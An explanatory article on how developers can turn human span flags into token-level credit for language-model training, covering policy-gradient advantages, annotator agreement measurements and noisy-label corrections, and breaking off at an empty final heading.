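# Learning Token-Level Credit from Human Span Flags

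## What a span flag says and what a token reward needs

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training changes the probability of each token separately. A person who checks the text and finds an answer false or dangerous will highlight a sentence, or perhaps a paragraph, without identifying the word at fault. This kind of mark on a stretch of consecutive text is called a span flag. Before a developer can train on it, some rule has to divide the blame among the tokens inside the span, and the result is token-level credit. This is a case of what researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) call credit assignment, the problem of deciding which actions in a long series deserve the praise or blame for how it ends.

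Developers already train on this kind of data. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes training data in which every token is labelled positive, neutral or negative. The labels come from human feedback on each step of the model's behaviour, so each token gets its label from the judgement of the step that contains it.

Consider a piece of school arithmetic. A train covers 180 km in 3 hours, and a model has to work out how far it goes in 4 hours at the same speed. The model writes:

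> its speed is 180 / 3 = 50 km/h. In 4 hours it covers 200 km.

A reader flags the first sentence. The speed should be 60 km/h and the distance 240 km. Without the full stop, the flagged sentence has nine tokens in this example: its, speed, is, 180, /, 3, =, 50, km/h. (Real software might split "km/h" into smaller pieces, but that doesn't matter here.) Eight tokens are fine. The decisive token, the one that makes the span bad, is "50". The 200 km in the next sentence is also wrong, but it follows correctly from the wrong speed.

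*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) writes a flag as a triple ⟨c, b, e⟩, where c is the category of error and b and e are the positions of the first and last tokens in the span. The flag on the train's speed would be ⟨incorrect fact, 1, 9⟩. The triple doesn't rank the nine tokens, and even b and e are unreliable, since two annotators seldom agree on exact boundaries. In *onPanda* (2026), people correct the output at the exact token. Such a correction would give the position of the mistake (the eighth token) and its replacement ("60"), neither of which a span flag supplies.

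### Tokens and the policy

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is the sequence of tokens before it, and θ is the set of the model's adjustable parameters. The prefix is the prompt followed by the earlier tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prefix and the action is the next token, so the policy is the model being trained.

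Logarithms turn the product into a sum, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The same holds for a span. Suppose the policy gave "50" a probability of 0.2 and each of the other eight tokens 0.9, so that the span had a probability of about 0.086. Halving the probability of either "50" or "km/h" would halve the span's probability, but halving that of "km/h" would do nothing to correct the arithmetic error. Knowing that the flagged span should be less likely therefore doesn't tell us which token's probability to lower.

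### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

Training may involve millions of responses, far more than people can read. Developers therefore use human labels to train a reward model to score text, and use its scores in place of fresh human judgments. The reward model usually gives one score for the whole response. Lambert notes that many implementations also treat the whole response as a single action, which leaves no smaller parts to reward separately.

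*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of feedback for training reward models on mathematics. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step of the reasoning. A reward model that scores steps is called a process reward model. Annotators marked each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one, which produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Process supervision gave more reliable reward models. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to easier credit assignment, because a step label shows where a solution went wrong, while a reward model trained only on outcomes has to infer the location.

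In the train example, an outcome label would mark the answer, 200 km, as wrong. A step label would mark the first sentence as wrong, which is more useful because it rules out the multiplication as the source of the error. But that sentence contains nine tokens, and the step label treats them all the same.

### The update, one token at a time

The family of training methods that language-model developers use most for reinforcement learning, policy-gradient methods, all change the parameters by a rule of this shape:

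$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make token y_t more likely after its prefix. The advantage A_t estimates how much that token raised or lowered the expected reward. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero does neither. Every token's gradient term is multiplied by an advantage, so developers assign token-level credit even if they never think about it.

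To define the advantage properly one needs a value function V, which gives the reward still to be expected from a given point in the text, averaged over the ways the policy might continue. Writing s_t for the prefix before token t and r_t for any reward that arrives with the token, and leaving out the discounting of later rewards (as nearly all work on language models does), Lambert gives

$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

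Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct final distance and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy gets the division right four times in five and makes no other mistakes. While the model writes "its speed is 180 / 3 =", the expected reward stays at 0.8, so all seven tokens have an advantage of zero. When it writes "50", the expected reward drops to 0, so that token has an advantage of −0.8. The expected reward then stays at 0, so "km/h" and every token in the second sentence have an advantage of zero. The advantages over the whole response add up to −0.8, which is the reward received minus the reward expected at the start. With a perfect value function, as here, all of that difference falls on the token that contains the mistake.

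In practice V is a learned estimate, and it depends on the policy. If a worse policy writes "50" after this prefix 98 times in 100, the expected reward just before the mistake is only 0.02, so "50" receives an advantage of −0.02, even though the division is as wrong as before. The advantage measures the change in the policy's expected reward, while a reader who flags a sentence is judging whether it is true.

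Many methods don't use a value function. Lambert contrasts PPO, an algorithm that learns one and gives each token its own advantage, with GRPO and RLOO, which compute a single advantage for the response and copy it to every token. Under GRPO and RLOO, "its" and "50" receive the same penalty. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses. A plausible reason is that the errors cancel. The phrase "its speed is" appears in right answers as often as in wrong ones, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly offset each other, while "50" appears only in wrong answers. Cancelling is harder in long responses, where thousands of correct tokens may receive the same penalty as one bad token. According to the survey, reasoning responses run from around 500 tokens to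 over 30,000 on hard competition problems. Cancelling also requires several responses to the same prompt, and people rarely flag that many. Wu and colleagues, for example, collected detailed feedback on one output per prompt.

### Three questions that one flag leaves open

Much of the confusion about span flags comes from running together questions that happen to have the same answer for the decisive token.

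*Is this token part of the bad passage?* This is a question about membership, and the flag answers it directly, boundary errors aside.

Whether a token made the passage bad is a causal question. One would answer it by changing the token, keeping the rest of the passage the same, and judging it again.

Only the last question, whether this token should become less likely after this prefix, is about the policy, and the update acts on the answer to it.

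The token "50" is part of the flagged passage, made the passage bad, and should become less likely after its prefix. The token "km/h" is also part of the flagged passage, but it did not make the passage bad. Replacing "50" with "60" makes the sentence true with "km/h" still in it, and no ordinary unit of speed would make "50" correct. Nor should "km/h" become less likely after its prefix, since a unit of speed should follow "its speed is 180 / 3 = 50". Next-token probabilities sum to one, so making "km/h" less likely would make other tokens more likely, perhaps "km" or "hours". The parameters that produce "km/h" after "= 50" also help to produce it after "= 60", so penalizing it could damage correct answers too.

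Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Learning from Others' Mistakes* about machine translation, where professional translators mark spans of error in a model's output. In their first example, the model wrote "a blessing in disguise" instead of "a blessing in adversity", and the translator's mark covers both tokens of "disguise", "dis" and "guise". But "guise" is about the most reasonable continuation of "a blessing in dis", so Zhang and colleagues would keep its probability high while lowering that of "dis". In their second example, the marked words are "a story about" and the right translation has "an example of". The mark is no reason to make the model use "a" or "about" less often in general.

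Training on tokens that come after an error may hardly matter, because their prefix contains something the corrected model should seldom write. Zhang and colleagues call such tokens off-trajectory and regard them as irrelevant at best and a source of noise at worst. Both "km/h" and the "200" of the second sentence are off-trajectory. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, describe the correctness of steps after an error as ill-defined. For example, "200" is wrong about the train but valid given the line above it.

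A token's causal effect also depends on the token it is compared with. Zhang's survey defines the causal credit of a token as the difference in expected reward between the text with that token and otherwise identical text with a reference token in its place, so the reference has to be declared. If the correct answer is "60", writing "50" instead lowers the reward from full to zero, but writing "50" instead of "45" changes nothing, because both are wrong. The survey therefore warns against using the word "credit" for causal contribution, predictive value and plausibility alike.

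### When no single token is bad

In the cases so far, the harm could be traced to particular tokens. *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (2026) gives an example where it can't, in which a picture of a bottle of bleach appears beside the text "drink it". The picture and the text are each harmless alone. The written equivalent is "Drink the bleach", where each word is ordinary but the combination is dangerous. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) formally defines this pattern for video, and the definition carries over to text fairly easily. Every component is harmless when judged in isolation, but some combination of two or more is harmful.

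A token can help make a sentence dangerous without being one the policy should learn to avoid. In "Drink the bleach", changing either "Drink" or "bleach" removes the danger ("Drink the water", "Lock away the bleach"), so by the test of changing one token, both made the sentence bad. But many good answers begin with "Drink", so training should make "bleach" less likely after "Drink the" without making "Drink" less likely at the start of a response.

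Some toxic text has no clear span for annotators to flag. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) describes the training data from a competition on finding toxic spans. In that data, 485 of 7,939 posts had no toxic span marked, although every post in the collection had been judged toxic. Some of these cases may result from disagreement among annotators rather than from the text. Still, *ToxCCIn* (2021), whose method assumes that a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic span, acknowledges that sarcasm and metaphor often leave no clearly identifiable span to mark.

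### Bags and instances

Multiple-instance learning is a general machine learning framework for labels that cover groups of items. The items are called instances and the groups are called bags, so here each token is an instance and each span is a bag. Only the bags have labels. The standard assumption, as Jia and colleagues state it, is that a bag is positive (here, bad) if and only if at least one of its instances is, or y(B) = max{y(x₁), …, y(xₙ)}. Under that assumption, the absence of a flag gives much more information than a flag. Nine tokens allow 512 patterns of good and bad. If a careful reader leaves the span unflagged, every token must be good, which leaves one pattern. A flag rules out only that pattern and leaves 511. The assumption works well enough for "50". It fails for "Drink the bleach" if each instance is a bare word, because all three words are harmless on their own. It can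 hold if an instance is a token together with its prefix, because "bleach" can then count as bad when it follows "Drink the". Jia and colleagues similarly define an instance as the reasoning up to and including a given step. A learner in this framework scores every instance, combines the scores into a bag score using a pooling rule, such as taking the largest, and compares the result with the human label.

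## How reliably people mark spans

Comparing a bag score with a human label helps only if the label is right. Two people looking for errors in the same text often mark different passages, and sometimes one of them marks nothing. Most measurements of this disagreement come from machine translation, where professional translators have marked errors in system output for years so that researchers can compare systems.

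### Two schemes for marking errors

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained rater marks each error in a translation, assigns it a category such as grammar or omission, and rates it major or minor. A major error usually lowers the translation's score by five points and a minor error by one. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a cheaper scheme, ESA. The annotator marks each error and its severity but not its category, then scores the whole segment (a sentence or a paragraph) from 0 to 100. Because there are no categories to learn, translators and bilingual speakers can do the work without MQM training.

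Both schemes serve to rank translation systems, which depends on how many errors there are and how bad they are, but depends little on their exact boundaries. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reproduces a version of the ESA instructions that asks for "the word or general area of the error" and adds that the highlight need not be exact. The designers of these schemes did not have token-level credit in mind.

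An omission leaves no tokens to mark, so ESA annotators choose a "missing" tag instead. A single mistake can produce several marks. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a German translation uses the wrong verb for "enter", and the annotator marks both the verb and its auxiliary.

### Measuring agreement

In the train example, Ann might flag the whole first sentence while Ben flags only "50", even though both have noticed the same mistake.

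*Exact match* is the share of spans with the same start and end. For Ann and Ben it is zero.

*Character-level F1* gives partial credit. Treat Ann's marks as the right answer. Precision is then the share of Ben's marked characters that Ann also marked, and recall is the share of Ann's marked characters that Ben also marked. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

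where |A| and |B| are the numbers of characters that each person marked and |A ∩ B| is the number that both marked. The sentence has 30 characters, counting spaces, and "50" has 2, so F1 is 4/32, or 0.125. Treating Ben's marks as the right answer gives the same result.

*Span-overlap F1* counts a span as matched if it shares at least one character with a span from the other person. Ann's only span overlaps Ben's only span, so they score 1, the maximum.

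None of these measures allows for luck, and two people who each marked half a text at random would overlap a good deal. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The response has 16 tokens, not counting full stops. Ann flags nine and Ben flags one of those nine, so they disagree on eight and D_o is 0.5. Together they gave 32 labels, 10 of them flags. Two labels drawn at random from the 32 would differ with probability 2 × 10 × 22 / (32 × 31), so D_e is 0.444. Alpha is therefore about −0.13, which is slightly worse than chance. Perfect agreement would give 1. Researchers often ask for at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions, though Almaghout and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for translation errors.

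The same two marks thus score 0, 0.125, 1 or −0.13 depending on the measure, so a figure for span agreement means little unless the measure is named. Alpha in this simple form also needs a fixed list of items for both people to label. It can be used on tokens but not on spans, because each annotator decides how many spans to mark. *ClaimPT* (2026), a collection of Portuguese news articles with marked claims, therefore reports overlap measures instead.

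### What the measurements show

Almaghout and colleagues at Apple compared human annotators on three collections of translations. Two come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, and the third is Apple's set of web pages in 70 language pairs. The table gives F1 between two annotators. In the last two columns, a match also requires both to choose the same severity.

| Translations | Scheme | Overlapping spans | Characters | Minor errors | Major errors |
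|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT23, 2 language pairs | MQM | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| WMT25, 14 language pairs | ESA | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Web pages, 70 language pairs | MQM | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The 0.51 comes from the most lenient measure, which counts two marks as matching if they share at least one character. If both people mark about as many errors, roughly half of each person's marks don't overlap with any of the other's. Careless boundaries can't explain that, though they may explain part of the smaller drop from 0.51 to 0.43. At least for translation, then, people disagree mainly because they flag different errors, and less because they mark different boundaries for the same error.

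Annotators agree less on minor errors than on major ones in both WMT collections, but they agree more on minor errors in the web pages. Agreement also varies by error category. On WMT23, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.19 for awkward style and 0.07 for wording that didn't suit the context.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average character-level F1 of 47.5% between two people, against 13.5% for the best automatic system entered. This F1 gives half credit where the severities differ. However, the fourteen human scores it lists average only 40%, and more than half are below 35%. The scores range from 12% (English to Japanese) to 93% (English to Maasai).

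The highest agreement scores are the least useful for finding a bad token, because two people can easily agree that a whole translation is bad. In translations into Maasai, annotators often marked the whole segment as one error. Translations into Egyptian Arabic scored 78%, but Almaghout and colleagues estimate that about 60% of them were in the wrong variety of Arabic, which annotators had been told to mark in full. The scores were 35% for Czech to German and 31% for English to Italian, where Lavie and colleagues describe the errors as mostly small and isolated.

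For toxic text, *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.55 on spans, almost the same as the 0.56 on whether a text is toxic at all. The span figure slightly overstates agreement, because the measure gives partial credit when one person's selection contains the other's, and annotators marked either the particular words that made a text toxic or the entire sentence. Both figures are below 0.667, so agreement was low even on whether a text was toxic, although the annotators had gone through three rounds of training.

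### Agreement on larger units

When Wu and colleagues collected feedback on answers to factual questions, their workers also seldom agreed on exact span boundaries. The workers marked spans that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked spans with factual errors, and judged whether the whole answer was complete. Two workers labelled each of 300 answers. They agreed on whether a sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant or repetitive in 83% of cases, on whether a sentence had a factual error in 92%, and on whether an answer was complete in 85%. Wu and colleagues used these three units for their labels, and trained one reward model on sub-sentences, one on sentences and one on whole answers.

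The percentages look less impressive after correcting for chance, commonly with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). About 48% of the sub-sentences in the training data had an error label, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about half the time, and the 83% becomes roughly 0.66. Three quarters of the answers were incomplete, so the 85% becomes 0.60. The same calculation gives about 0.8 for factual errors, but that figure is less certain because the counts leave out sentences flagged only for irrelevance. Wu and colleagues also selected the workers, choosing 15 from about 70 applicants, and gave them a human-written answer for reference.

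Ann and Ben would agree perfectly at the sentence level, since both flag the first sentence and leave the second alone. But a sentence label loses the information in Ben's mark that the mistake was "50". Wu and colleagues also discarded precise marks by dropping spans of fewer than five words from the training data for irrelevance and repetition, because most of these spans carried little information or came from unusually strict workers. That may be sensible for padding and repetition. They did not apply the rule to factual errors, where it would have removed Ben's mark and kept Ann's.

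Marking the errors in one answer took a worker about six minutes and cost $1.65. For the same time and cost, a worker could read four answers and give six preferences between pairs. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. Workers agreed more on each kind of error mark than on the preferences, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the error marks having more concrete definitions.

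### Boundary errors, missed errors and real disagreement

A span that is too wide marks correct tokens, such as "its speed is", as wrong. A span that is too narrow can do more harm. If an annotator notices the wrong speed but marks only "km/h", a correct token is flagged and the wrong number is not. Span width depends partly on the annotator's habits. In *MockConf* (2025), where annotators divided interpreted speech into spans, one person's spans were nearly twice as long as the others'. Having several people annotate each text would reduce the effect of such a habit, but Wu and colleagues, like most developers on a budget, had only one worker for most answers.

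Annotators seem to agree fairly well on a span's boundaries once they have both found the same thing. In *ClaimPT*, they often disagreed on which passages were claims, with an F1 of 0.54 even after excluding documents that only one of them had annotated. When they agreed that something was a claim, F1 was between 0.76 and 0.93 for its exact extent, who made it and when. *MisSpans* (2026), on false statements in fake news, similarly reports much higher agreement when any overlap counts as a match.

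Missed errors are more damaging. Multiple-instance learning treats every token in an unflagged span as good, so when an annotator misses an error, the decisive token is labeled good. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested how often this happens by planting nonsense in translations. For example, they changed "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" to "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Professional translators marked the planted errors only 56% of the time. Yet they scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, so some of them evidently noticed a problem without marking it.

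The number of marks also depends heavily on who is marking. On the same English to German translations, Kocmi and colleagues report 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment from two groups using ESA. Of two groups using MQM, one marked 0.53 errors per segment, and the other, which had done the marking for the original competition, marked 3.37, about six times as many.

In a real disagreement, both people have read the passage carefully and judge it differently. Ben might also flag "200 km" as false, while Ann accepts it because it follows from the wrong speed. A third annotator would add a vote but wouldn't settle which judgement the model should learn. A developer has to decide that, perhaps by writing a rule about errors that follow from earlier ones. Until then, "200" has no correct label, and its reward depends on who happened to read the answer.

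Marks alone don't show why annotators disagree. In an example from *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), four annotators looked for unsupported claims in a scientific paper. Three marked the words "multilingual BERT" (the name of a language model), and the fourth marked nothing. The fourth may have overlooked the phrase or thought it needed no support.

Showing people each other's marks can help explain why their marks differ. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators revise a finished set of MQM marks without telling them where it came from. When the marks were another translator's, they deleted only 21% to 25% and changed about 12%, but added more than half as many new ones. Even when revising their own marks, translators added 30% to 41% more. This suggests that most mismatched marks in translation come from oversight,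 since people usually accept an error once somebody points it out. However, people may accept marks too readily, which would weaken this inference.

Zouhar and colleagues had some translators redo their ESA annotations two months later. Segment scores calculated from the marks correlated at 0.28 with the same person's earlier scores and at 0.33 with another person's. This also suggests that stable differences of opinion are not the main cause of disagreement. If they were, people should agree with themselves much better than with others. However, these correlations only compare scores, so they don't show whether the marks fell on the same words.

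A second pass modestly improves agreement. Riley and colleagues measured a character-level F1 of 0.31 for Chinese to English and 0.32 for English to German between two translators working independently. These scores rose to 0.36 and 0.39 after one translator revised their own marks and the other had theirs revised by a colleague.

### Letting a model mark first

Language models can also mark spans, at far lower cost. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with paid crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. Both looked for errors in short texts, such as weather forecasts, that a model had written from data. Crowdworkers cost about $500 per thousand texts and took 129 seconds per text, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, cost $3.60 and took 22 seconds. The best models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers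 agreed with each other.

Matching crowdworkers is a low standard, because many of their marks are wrong. Kasner and colleagues reviewed 108 of the crowdworkers' marks and judged 45% correct and 29% plainly wrong. Most of the rest had the wrong category. They judged 49.5% of the models' marks correct, in a sample that also included a harder task, finding propaganda techniques in news. Professional translators are harder for models to match. On the WMT25 translations, Almaghout and colleagues found a character-level F1 of at most 0.18 between a person and any of four models, compared with 0.43 between two people. None of the four was among the strongest systems of 2026, so the gap may be narrower now.

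Instead of replacing people, a model can mark errors first for people to correct. Zouhar and colleagues had GPT-4 mark likely errors before translators saw the text, and the translators' time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. Most of that gain came from having more marks, since errors marked per segment rose from 0.45 to 1.63 while time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. In the study by Riley and colleagues, machine marks saved 12% of the time for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German. Their translators were more thorough from the start, finding 2.7 times as many errors as the software, so they still had most of the marking to do.

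Whether the machine's marks bias people depends on the person and the kind of mistake. Zouhar and colleagues planted errors and deliberately left them unhighlighted. Translators with machine help still marked 71% of these errors, compared with 56% without help, so the study gives little evidence that annotators stop looking beyond the highlighted passages. The translators also didn't correct less as the job went on.

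False marks are a bigger problem. Riley and colleagues planted marks on one or two words where none of three translators had found an error. The revising translators kept 13% of these marks for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. A few people account for much of this, as the median translator kept only 9% and 14%, while one kept 79%. Planting a few false marks is therefore an easy way to find out whose corrections to trust.

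Machine help also makes agreement harder to interpret. When translators started from GPT-4's marks, the correlation between two translators' mark-based scores rose from 0.33 to 0.67, which Zouhar and colleagues attribute to the shared starting marks. Comparing two people's work exposes some of the mistakes they make separately, but a false mark that both accept from a model counts as agreement.

Zouhar and colleagues also found that skipping the segments in which GPT-4 marked nothing would save almost a quarter of the budget and barely change the ranking of translation systems. This shortcut is riskier for token-level credit, because every error that GPT-4 missed in those segments would enter the training data as clean text. They warn of a bias towards systems built on the model that does the marking, because GPT-4 came first among the translation systems both in its own marking and in the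 scores that people gave with its help. If a developer has a model mark its own output before people check it, the errors that the model cannot detect may get the fewest flags.

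## Copying a span's label to all its tokens

The simplest way to turn span flags into token labels is to label every token in a flagged span "bad" and every other token "harmless". A developer can then train an ordinary classifier on the labeled tokens and use its scores as token-level credit. In the train example, this method mislabels eight of the nine flagged tokens.

Ordinary fine-tuning also copies one label, approval, to every token in an answer, so the model treats them all as equally worth learning. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets*, left some tokens out of training, including any that the model already predicted with more than 95% probability. Accuracy rose by up to 13.7%. The omitted tokens were unhelpful rather than wrong, so this gain measures the harm from treating all tokens alike, not the harm from wrong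 labels. Copying a flag to every token in a span causes both kinds of harm.

### How many labels are wrong

If ten of 1,000 tokens are decisive and each is in its own flagged span of nine tokens, copying each span's label to all its tokens marks 90 tokens as bad, 80 of which are harmless. The flip rate, the share of tokens of one true class that receive the opposite label, is therefore zero for decisive tokens and 80/990, or 8.1%, for harmless ones.

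Annotators also miss errors. If they miss three of the ten, the counts change as follows.

| | All errors flagged | 30% of errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens marked bad | 90 | 63 |
| Decisive tokens marked harmless | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Harmless tokens marked bad | 80 of 990 (8.1%) | 56 of 990 (5.7%) |
| Wrong labels in total | 80 | 59 |

Overall label accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the data because it rises when annotators miss errors. Each missed error adds one wrong label and removes eight. Marking every token harmless would produce only ten wrong labels, but the labels would provide no information.

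In both columns, one in nine tokens marked bad is decisive. A developer who used the copied labels directly as penalties would put eight ninths of the penalty on harmless tokens. A classifier can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on, because wrong labels on common words such as "its" can average out over many sentences, much as wrong penalties can under GRPO. Whether they do depends on how the labels come to be wrong.

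### Random flips

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) sets out the usual models of label noise. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of flipping. Under class-conditional noise, the chance depends only on the item's true class. Under instance-dependent noise, it also depends on the item itself. Copying flips the labels of decisive and harmless tokens at different rates, so the class-conditional model is the simplest of the three that could describe the resulting noise.

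Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out what a classifier can learn under class-conditional noise. Write η(x) for the true probability that a token x is bad, and η̃(x) for the probability that it carries a bad label. Let ρ₊ be the flip rate for bad tokens and ρ₋ the flip rate for harmless ones. A token can come to carry a bad label in two ways. Either it is bad and its label did not flip, or it is harmless and its label did. Adding the two probabilities gives

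$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-\rho_+)\,\eta(x) + \rho_-\,(1-\eta(x)) = (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\eta(x) + \rho_-$$

This is a straight line in η(x), and it slopes upwards as long as the two flip rates add up to less than 1. A token with a higher true probability of being bad then also has a higher probability of being labelled bad, so a classifier that learned the noisy probabilities perfectly would rank the tokens in the right order.

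With 30% of errors missed, the line is η̃ = 0.643η + 0.057. A token that is certainly harmless is labelled bad 5.7% of the time, and one that is certainly bad is labelled bad 70% of the time. A token is more likely bad than not when η exceeds 0.5, so the cut-off on the noisy probability falls to 0.378. A developer who kept the usual cut-off of 0.5 on the noisy scores would pass every token whose true probability of being bad was below 0.69. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) also concludes that finding the threshold is the only difficulty under this kind of noise.

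Token rewards need the right magnitudes as well as the right ranking. If a developer used the noisy probabilities as penalties, the 990 harmless tokens would receive a total penalty of 56 (990 × 0.057) and the ten decisive tokens a total of 7. The policy could then reduce its penalty by writing less. Subtracting 0.057 from each score and dividing by 0.643 recovers the true probabilities and removes this incentive.

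### A loss that cancels the flips

The correction can also take place during training. A loss ℓ(s, y) measures how badly a score s fits a label y, where y is + for bad and − for harmless. Natarajan and colleagues looked for a replacement loss ℓ̃ that uses only the noisy label but equals, on average over the flips, the ordinary loss on the true label. A bad token keeps its label with probability 1 − ρ₊ and a harmless one with probability 1 − ρ₋, so the replacement must satisfy two equations:

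$$(1-\rho_+)\,\tilde\ell(s,+) + \rho_+\,\tilde\ell(s,-) = \ell(s,+)$$

$$(1-\rho_-)\,\tilde\ell(s,-) + \rho_-\,\tilde\ell(s,+) = \ell(s,-)$$

Multiplying the first by 1 − ρ₋ and the second by ρ₊, then subtracting, eliminates ℓ̃(s, −). The same steps with the roles exchanged eliminate ℓ̃(s, +). The solutions are

$$\tilde\ell(s,+) = \frac{(1-\rho_-)\,\ell(s,+) - \rho_+\,\ell(s,-)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}, \qquad \tilde\ell(s,-) = \frac{(1-\rho_+)\,\ell(s,-) - \rho_-\,\ell(s,+)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

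In the example with all errors flagged, ρ₊ is 0 and ρ₋ is 80/990, so a token marked bad keeps its ordinary loss, and a token marked harmless gets (990 ℓ(s, −) − 80 ℓ(s, +)) / 910. Suppose the classifier gives all 990 harmless tokens the same score s. The 80 wrongly marked bad contribute 80 ℓ(s, +) in total, and the other 910 contribute 990 ℓ(s, −) − 80 ℓ(s, +). The 80 ℓ(s, +) terms cancel, leaving 990 ℓ(s, −), the same loss that correct labels would have given.

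The correction requires more data. In the error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove, it multiplies one term by (1 + |ρ₊ − ρ₋|) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). This factor is 1.18 when all errors are flagged and 1.93 when 30% are missed. For linear classifiers, the term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting the factor takes about 1.4 times as much data in the first case and 3.7 times in the second. These figures come from an upper bound, so the actual increase may be smaller.

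Their experiments with randomly flipped labels are consistent with this. On a two-dimensional benchmark, an ordinary classifier reached 88.5% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped, against 90.8% with clean labels. It needed no correction because labels in both classes were flipped at the same rate. On a heart-disease data set with only 270 cases, a classifier trained with the corrected loss reached 83% accuracy at a flip rate of 20% but 57% at 40%, hardly better than always guessing the more common class.

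A developer has to know the flip rates to apply the correction, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck of such methods. Flags alone don't determine the rates. If a group of tokens is labeled bad 70% of the time, perhaps all of them are bad and annotators missed 30%, or perhaps 70% are bad and annotators missed none. The title of *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) states the general result.

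Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, avoid this problem by using the most clear-cut items. Setting η to 0 in the equation for the line gives η̃ = ρ₋, so the lowest noisy probability in the data estimates the flip rate for harmless tokens. Setting η to 1 gives the other rate in the same way. The method fails if no token is clear-cut. We can measure the rates more directly by paying careful annotators to label single tokens in a small sample and counting the flips. Rough estimates may be good enough, since Natarajan and colleagues found that misstating the rates usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

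### Spans made of independent tokens

Span flags would produce exactly this kind of noise if the tokens in a span had nothing to do with each other. Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, reduce multiple-instance learning with independent instances to learning with one-sided random noise, in which only one class has wrong labels. Suppose that every span has r tokens, drawn independently from the same source, that a share p of all tokens is bad, and that readers flag every span with a bad token in it. Take one token from each span and give it the span's label. If the token is bad, the label is right. If the token is harmless, the label is wrong whenever at least one of the other r − 1 tokens is bad:

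$$\rho_+ = 0, \qquad \rho_- = 1-(1-p)^{\,r-1}$$

Because the tokens are independent, this rate is the same for every harmless token, as the class-conditional model requires. So any class of rules that is learnable under one-sided noise is also learnable from bags.

If one token in a hundred is bad, the flip rate for harmless tokens is 7.7% for spans of nine tokens, 39% for spans of 50 and 86% for spans of 200. The rate never reaches 100%, so in principle the ranking is preserved at any span length. But by the same bound as before, spans of 50 tokens need about five times as much data as clean token labels, and spans of 200 need about 190 times as much.

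Independence also lets us correct the loss using the share of harmless tokens instead of the flip rates. Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, first compute the loss as if every item were bad. They then use the contents of unflagged bags as a sample of harmless items to replace the part of the loss that was wrong. On images and texts, they report results similar to training on true labels for every item. However, they filled their bags by drawing items at random, which made the items independent. They also found that the loss has to be bounded. Their formula, like that of Natarajan and colleagues, subtracts a term, and if that term can grow without limit, a flexible model can drive the total far below zero by overfitting single examples.

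### Flips that depend on the context

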